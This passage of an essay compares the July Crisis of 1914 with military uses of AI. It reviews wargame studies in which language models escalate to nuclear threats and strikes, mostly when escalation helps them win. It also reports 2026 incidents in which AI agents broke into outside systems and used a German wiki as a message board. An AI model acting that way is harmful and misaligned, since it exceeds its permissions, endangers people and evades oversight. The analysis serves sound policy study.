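Serbia's reply of 25 July accepted most of the demands in the ultimatum, with reservations about several. The only demand it refused outright was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal investigation on Serbian soil. Wilhelm returned early from his cruise on 27 July, and a senior German official told a British diplomat that the foreign office regretted his return. The foreign office had the Serbian text that day, but Bethmann Hollweg did not send it to the palace until night. As a result, Wilhelm decided there was no reason for war only on 28 July, the morning Austria-Hungary declared it.

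Nobody has proved that the German chancellor deliberately withheld Serbia's reply from Wilhelm. Software could have given Wilhelm a German translation on the evening of 25 July, more than two days before Austria-Hungary declared war. But a busy leader would probably have read a one-page summary instead. The historian Christopher Clark thinks the reply was skilfully evasive and conceded much less than Wilhelm believed, and Vienna thought so too. A person or program would have had to decide whether the summary began with the demands Serbia accepted or with its reservations.

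The second case began on the afternoon of 1 August, when Wilhelm signed the order for general mobilisation. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, who thought Grey was offering to keep Britain and France neutral if Germany fought only Russia. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because his staff had spent a year working out how to deploy more than a million men and an improvised deployment would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies.

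Wilhelm told Moltke that his uncle would have given a different answer, but he could not check Moltke's claim. After the war General Hermann von Staabs, who had run the staff's railway section, published calculations meant to show that four of Germany's seven western armies could have been in the east by mid-August. He was defending his department's reputation, so his figures call for some caution. They still suggest that Moltke may have called the move impossible when it was only difficult, and that a second estimate of the railway timetables might have let the argument continue.

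The same evening shows why a ready plan can be dangerous. Grey had made no such offer, or at least none that his government would stand by. King George V said so in a telegram that arrived late that night, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked. With an AI system that could produce an eastern timetable in an hour, Wilhelm might have sent trains towards Russia because of a misunderstanding.

Who controls the data also matters. Moltke's staff held the railway records, so a planning tool they ran would probably have confirmed what they already believed. Wilhelm would then have had to dispute the tool's calculations as well as Moltke's advice.

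### What armed forces already use

AI decision support systems sort intelligence, forecast an opponent's moves or propose options, while people formally decide. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen and helps officers pick targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to more than $1 billion, and NATO bought a version of the system.

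Other projects come closer to Moltke's job. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose the data company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in planning and wargaming, starting with the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. That July it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations describe a likely use, in which a staff officer at the American command in Europe gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Their paper *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that American national-security agencies have already begun to use business versions of well-known models.

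The American plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services has five lines of effort, one of which is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under the plan, AI is to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. The connected system may still be a long way off, since in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure progress.

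Less is known about China. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the Chinese army's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" that directed forces in simulated wars but was confined to the laboratory. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system based on DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Such claims are good evidence of what Chinese researchers want to build, but not of what commanders use. Chinese military scholars have also expressed many doubts in their articles about whether the technology is reliable enough.

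Some heads of government use language models themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion, though his spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information. Nobody outside government knows whether an American or Chinese leader has chosen among options that a model drafted, and the leader may not know either.

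### The promise of human control

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never said this together. Their statement is not a treaty and does not define control, and neither government can check whether the other follows it.

Neither government is known to have withdrawn from it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) counts the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. The others are Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states it leaves out.

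The larger gap is that the Lima statement covers a leader's decision but not the advice behind it. A president who reads an AI summary of satellite warnings and picks one of three options written by a model has still made a human decision. The American nuclear policy of 2022 went further, promising to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That wording covers the advice, but it would still allow an officer to pass on a model's assessment after a glance.

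Governments may also be tempted to give up some control deliberately. In 2025 Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz published survey experiments with British members of Parliament and members of the public, based on a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that nuclear threats could seem more credible if an automated system would carry them out, because the leader could not easily back down. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 frightened Germany partly because it was also hard to back down from.

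### Crisis experiments with language models

Two studies from 2024 started most of the present worry about AI advice. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, and every model tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices varied considerably with the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

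Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since built a more elaborate game, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

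At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting line, in about 7 per cent of choices. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

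Deadlines changed who won. In games with no deadline except a distant 40-turn maximum, Claude won all six of its games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In games with a stated deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2 was cautious when it had time but escalated sharply when it was about to lose.

By turn 11 of one 12-turn deadline game, Claude had about four-fifths of the advantage it needed for outright victory. It wrote that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Germany's leaders made a similar inference about Russia in 1914, partly because Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909.

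Payne cannot show that a deadline alone can turn a cautious adviser into a reckless one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the survival of the regime, and other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. If a deadline alone could have this effect, it would be alarming, since governments set deadlines in crises, as Austria-Hungary and Germany both did in July 1914.

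The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough won. Conceding while the opponent pressed forward was therefore a quick way to lose. GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war itself, which it did once.

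Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked models single questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions of the crisis scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

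Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23 per cent (GLM, from another Chinese company). Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The nuclear share depended more on which country the model was advising than on the wording of the prompt. Across all eight models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised it by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

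In an earlier experiment, AI models almost never chose the most aggressive option. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) offered five models three choices in a military dispute, called negotiate, match and escalate. Negotiating brought a small, certain benefit, matching had a 50% chance of bringing twice that benefit, and escalating had a 25% chance of bringing four times that benefit, so all three were worth the same on average. Of 965 recorded answers to the military scenarios, 13 were "escalate", and 12 of those came from a French version of one scenario.

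Payne tested whether models share the human tendency, described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, to take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In a maritime crisis, the models chose to match the opponent in 45 per cent of answers when the situation was described in terms of gains and in 75 per cent when it was described in terms of losses. The effect was much weaker in a dispute over a trade route, and it disappeared when Payne replaced the story with arithmetic alone. Conrad could have described Austria-Hungary's position in July 1914 either way, as a chance to secure the south or as a last chance to avoid ruin, and he chose the second.

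In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was modest by the standards of the time, rated 640 versions of a proposed military intervention from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23. Heavy civilian deaths lowered it by less than 10 points. A closing window of opportunity, the argument for preventive war that strongly influenced Moltke, rarely made a significant difference by itself, although two larger models gave it more weight. In Payne's nuclear games, models often argued that they had to act before the balance shifted, but their scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

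### Why the results conflict

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026), analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe three versions of a game in which AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The analysts expected nuclear war. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely, and they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

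League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot separate the effect of free moves from that of having no assigned goal. Their result still fits the other experiments well. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told each of nine models that it was advising a nuclear power in an academic game and that its leaders expected it to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory at no risk. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

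The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Did escalation pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, nuclear games | Choose from 30 options, for up to 40 turns | Yes, in territory | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move after nine fixed rounds | Yes, with certain victory | From 0% to 100% launches, by model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer once, from five options | No score | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% of crisis answers |
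| Payne, framing study | Answer once, from three options | No more than negotiating | "Escalate" in 13 of 965 answers |
| League and Dawson | Describe moves freely over several turns | Only the third version set a goal | Nuclear use only in the third version |

Models escalated most often where it helped them win. This looks like the best single explanation of the results, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. It is only partly reassuring, because leaders in a real crisis have goals and will share them with their advisers. The ministers in Vienna wanted demands that Serbia would reject, and an adviser that took that goal as given would have helped write them.

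The options a model is given also affect its advice. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of crisis answers and 39 per cent of the others, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions. In the arms-control questions, 14 of 24 answers rejected both cooperation and refusal and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Grey's conference and Wilhelm's "Halt in Belgrade" were also conditional proposals, which a fixed list of options would have left out.

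Another difficulty is that in a game of many moves, each side reacts to a rival that is also escalating. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of ten may look restrained in a single test, but over 20 turns at the same rate, it would recommend at least one 88 per cent of the time if each answer were independent. However, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes another set of simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

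Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, look for the cause of models' escalation in their training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, with far less on how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. A model trained on the public texts would miss those doubts. The argument is plausible, but it does not explain why League and Dawson's players kept the peace in their first two versions.

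Historical texts can also mislead a model into repeating past events. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that classified a crisis as "another 1914" might likewise predict that events would unfold as they did then.

Language changed some models' answers in Touchent's study. With both sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. The language of the reasoning seems to matter most. Given an English prompt in which its side was already winning, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese also more often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had left out. French had no consistent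 effect. It reduced Claude's launches to zero where its side was winning, but raised those of Gemini Pro 3.1 from 53 to 100 per cent. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian.

Users can also shift the answers deliberately. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choices, cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. A short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and ended nuclear use in their runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested one small model ten times per setting and did not measure whether its countries still achieved their aims. A minister who wants a war could also presumably write an equally short instruction that makes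 a model more aggressive.

Developers have since released more capable successors to the models in all these experiments. Models from both 2023 and 2025 tended to escalate in games, so the tendency may well persist, but how often a particular old model made nuclear threats is weak evidence of what its successors would do. The finding that models are sensitive to goals, options and wording is probably more durable, because it has appeared in so many different experimental designs.

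### Whether people check the advice

A cautious leader can still reject bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this less likely when the adviser is an AI. People also often reject a machine's advice too readily, an error called algorithm aversion.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary citizens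 in no danger, so the study is better evidence of how trust changes with familiarity than of what generals would do. Many ministers probably know a little about AI, like the participants who were most likely to trust it too much.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, shot it down and killed both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant. The Israeli army denied using the system this way and said analysts had to verify every target independently.

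People also make bad decisions when the machine is right. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but tense sailors reported that it was descending towards them. In September 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false, later explaining that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. The warning was simple enough for him to judge by common sense, but errors in a well-written 30-page assessment are much harder to see.

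Asking a model the same question several times might help. Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times. The answers varied on 57 per cent of the prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked five times would therefore often see that a recommendation that seemed confident the first time was not consistent. But the same variation would let an officer who had already made up his mind keep asking until he got the answer he wanted.

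Consistent advice can still be biased. Gemini, the model that gave the same answer most often, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times shows precisely which way it leans, but not that the leaning is a bias. To detect the bias, a staff needs a comparison from outside the model, such as a different model or people who still practise doing the analysis themselves.

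### When rivals use similar models

American and Chinese commanders may end up with similar AI advisers. Most language models learn from much the same public texts, and Chinese researchers have adapted American open models for military work. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models and found no national pattern. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek were the most inclined to recommend nuclear threats, but another Chinese model, Baidu's ERNIE, was the least inclined.

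Similar AI advisers should help in one way, because in Fearon's bargaining model two sides settle more easily when they share an estimate of their odds of winning a war. But each side would give its system different secrets, so the estimates could still differ, and a shared estimate is useful only if it is roughly right.

A shared mistake about the value of striking first could prevent a settlement. Suppose state A's true chance of winning a war against state B is 0.55 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and the losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of whatever is in dispute for A and 0.15 for B. A then demands at least 0.45 of what is in dispute, and B will concede up to 0.6, so they can settle. Now suppose both governments use an AI model that overrates the attacker's chances by 0.1. Both then believe A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.35 if B does. A demands at least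 0.55, B will concede only 0.5, and no split satisfies both. Europe's general staffs made this kind of mistake before 1914, when they studied the same wars and many of them came to believe in the offensive.

The only evidence here on models playing copies of themselves comes from Payne's games, and it is thin because Payne ran just one such game per model. Two copies of Claude were making nuclear moves by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost ground. In both games each player rated the other as credible, so trusting what the opponent would do helped to keep the peace only when the opponent was restrained. The scenarios may account for part of the difference, since the Claude game set a rising power against a declining one and the GPT-5.2 game was a dispute over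 an alliance.

Similar advisers would also be easier to predict. League and Dawson expect a state to gain an advantage if it knows which model its rival uses and what that model tends to recommend. The state could test a message on a copy of the model before sending it. With such a test, Nicholas might have learned that his telegram of 30 July 1914, which he meant to be reassuring, would infuriate Wilhelm. A government preparing to attack could also use this method to find the wording most likely to make its rival's adviser recommend waiting.

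## Private AI developers

A government can test a message on a copy of its rival's AI adviser only if a supplier, usually a private company, will provide the copy. Private actors also influenced the crisis of 1914. A secret society armed the assassins, and private manufacturers sold guns to most of the armies that fought.

### The Black Hand and Krupp

Serbian officers and nationalists founded the Black Hand in 1911 to unite all Serbs in one state, by violence if necessary. Its leading member, Colonel Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, also headed Serbian military intelligence. His associates in Belgrade gave Princip and his friends four pistols and six small bombs and helped them cross the border. The Serbian cabinet had not ordered this, and Prime Minister Pašić was Apis's political enemy.

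Austria-Hungary did look for proof. Friedrich von Wiesner, a lawyer from Berchtold's ministry, spent two days in Sarajevo reading the evidence and telegraphed his findings on 13 July. He named an army major and a railway employee in Belgrade who had supplied the weapons, and reported that Serbian border officials had smuggled the assassins across. But he found no proof that the Serbian government was complicit, and thought the evidence suggested it was not. He never discovered Apis's part in the plot.

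Wiesner's telegram did not slow Vienna down, because the ministers had agreed six days earlier to provoke a war. They used his findings to write the ultimatum, which demanded the arrest of the two men and blamed the wrong society. In its reply, Serbia offered to submit any remaining disagreement to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers, but Vienna ignored the offer.

In 1914, arms makers had little control over how armies used the weapons they sold. The German company Krupp had made most of the heavy guns in the Belgian forts at Liège, and that August Krupp howitzers helped to destroy those forts. Once an army had bought a gun, it needed only shells and a crew to fire it. An AI company often keeps running its product after the sale, so it can update a model, refuse certain uses or cut off a customer.

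Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Their software can cause an incident that no government ordered. When they supply an army, they can set conditions on how it uses their models, or withdraw them. They can also lobby for policies that alarm a rival power, as arms makers did before 1914.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

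An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running software, without a person approving each one. In 2026, agents repeatedly got into computer systems without permission, usually while their developers were training or testing them.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI also said that one of its models got into another organisation's website during an incident at Irregular, a contractor that tests models. Irregular paused the tests and reported related incidents involving other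 developers.

The intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, is a better guide to what could happen between states, because the victim was a government. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in chronological order.

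| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
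| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

The whole July Crisis would have fitted into the first 54 days with more than two weeks to spare.

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". Albanese ordered an inquiry that would also examine why the government had not detected the breach itself. He also objected that OpenAI had sent its notice to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts". By the end of September it had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI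 apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid government review. He plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would create an AI regulator and require companies to report AI breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they now decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

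On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on U.S. federal websites during the summer, and hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. One agent had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The research group Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that both agencies found no harm. *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* (Financial Express) reports that OpenAI had by then contacted dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour.

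OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose every incident. Fortune (2026) described a report by outside researchers on OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that the company knew about it. OpenAI discussed the "wiki incident" publicly only after a Reuters story, and then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

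Cory Alpert writes in *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the Medicare case raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions "without a political decision behind them". The Black Hand also acted without a government's decision, but the two cases left different evidence. Austro-Hungarian police arrested Princip within minutes, and within days the plotters were naming the men who had armed them. Australia had no suspect to question and learned of the intrusion only when the company responsible sent an email.

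### When a state answers for a company

Australia never suggested that Washington had ordered the intrusion, but a rival might. International law has rules for deciding when a state is responsible for what private people do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out the usual version of these rules in a set of articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding customary law.

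A state is responsible for the acts of its officials and soldiers, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the acts of private people only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it held that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had trained, armed and paid the contras, but it had not controlled the particular operations in which they committed the crimes. Adoption is easier to prove. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran became responsible for the occupation once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it.

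Under these rules, the United States was not responsible for the Medicare intrusion merely because OpenAI is American and sells to the Pentagon. If an American military unit had been running the agent, the United States would probably have been responsible, even if the agent had not followed its instructions. A company testing an agent under a government contract would be an intermediate case.

The same rules might have helped Austria-Hungary in 1914. Apis was a Serbian officer, and his associates used bombs from a Serbian state arsenal. Austria-Hungary could have argued that Serbia was responsible for his actions whether or not Pašić had approved them. Serbia could have replied that Apis was acting as a conspirator and not in his official role.

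States have a separate duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice applied it against Albania in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Governments disagree about how far this duty covers computer networks. Because the duty depends on knowledge, a government that does not require its companies to report incidents may be harder to hold responsible than one that does.

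A state that suffers an unlawful intrusion may take proportionate measures to make the other state stop, but it may use force only against an armed attack, and copying files does not count as an armed attack. These rules could help a leader explain why he is holding back. They would have little effect during a crisis, because a court judgment takes years and a government under attack acts on what its intelligence services suspect.

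### Suppliers that can refuse

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the clearest case of a company influencing a war by controlling a service. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request on 26 February 2022, and Ukrainian units soon depended on it for communications and for flying drones. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so it could guide explosive boats to the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

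Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut off Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during the Ukrainian counter-offensive of autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Early in 2026, at Ukraine's request, the company restricted service to registered terminals. Ukrainian officials said this cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled terminals.

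Like Kennedy in October 1962, Musk weighed a military gain against a small chance of nuclear war, but he had no intelligence service and did not answer to voters. He may also have overestimated the risk, since Ukraine later did great damage to Russian ships around Crimea without provoking a nuclear response.

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was in a dispute with its own government over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the company's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let him bar its products from defence contracts.

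Anthropic challenged both decisions, and the courts disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, struck down the decision made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained, but did not let it use a contract dispute as grounds for a wider campaign against the company.

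On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Department of War's supply chain under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority did not require hostile intent because the act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought the act did require it. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the other designation remained blocked.

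The majority's reasoning applies beyond one contract. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, the judges held that the risk lay partly in the model's training, which could limit what the armed forces could do with it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that people might die if Claude refused during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable.

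The two cases differ in how easily the customer could go elsewhere. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, so one man's refusal could stop an attack. The Pentagon had contracts with three other AI companies, and OpenAI announced an agreement to work on classified networks hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. A developer's refusal therefore cannot be relied on to restrain a government that is set on war. It matters most when the government has built one company's model into its plans and discovers the company's limits on its use only after a crisis has begun, as Sazonov learned in July 1914 that his generals had no workable plan for partial mobilisation.

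A rival could also misread a refusal. If an American company cut off a service near Taiwan, Beijing might take this as a sign that Washington was backing down, even though the company had made the decision alone.

### Selling the race

Arms companies before 1914 profited from fear of foreign armies, and some encouraged it. H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the British government for years that Krupp was secretly expanding its capacity to make naval guns. His claims contributed to the panic of 1909, when Britain decided to lay down eight battleships instead of four. Germany built far fewer than the Admiralty had feared. In 1913 the socialist deputy Karl Liebknecht read the German parliament a letter in which an arms company asked its Paris agent to plant a story that France was doubling its orders for machine guns, apparently so that Germany would buy more.

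American technology companies have made similar use of China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI already had a large Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War".

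Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long called for tighter controls on chip exports, warning that China could overtake the United States militarily if it built powerful AI first. The article concedes that some people who give such warnings have legitimate concerns, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. The article is not neutral either, because the publication's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research institutes that shaped this policy.

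An executive who says that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the others is mostly addressing Congress. Chinese planners can read the same warning, and it gives them a reason to fear an American lead.

In 2026 some of the same people began asking to slow down. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development, first within the industry and then internationally. Altman agreed. On 22 November Wang, now at Meta, warned in an essay that people might not keep control of superintelligence and called on researchers to leave the "default path". Trump rejected a slowdown, using the argument that the companies had made in Washington for years. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead.

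A Chinese official might reasonably doubt the companies' sincerity, since a general slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead. OpenAI's decision to pause its training is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, because it delayed the company's work. But only governments can make promises to Beijing, and the American government has not promised to slow down.

### Companies and the state in China

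No Chinese developer could have fought its defence ministry in court as Anthropic did. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the government halted his finance company's stock market launch days before it was due. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

Beijing does not necessarily know what its developers' models are doing. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write that the government has broad powers over technology companies, but that oversight is divided among several ministries and agencies, with no single specialist body for testing AI. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models or inspect their internal logs, according to the version of the essay published in Delo as *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

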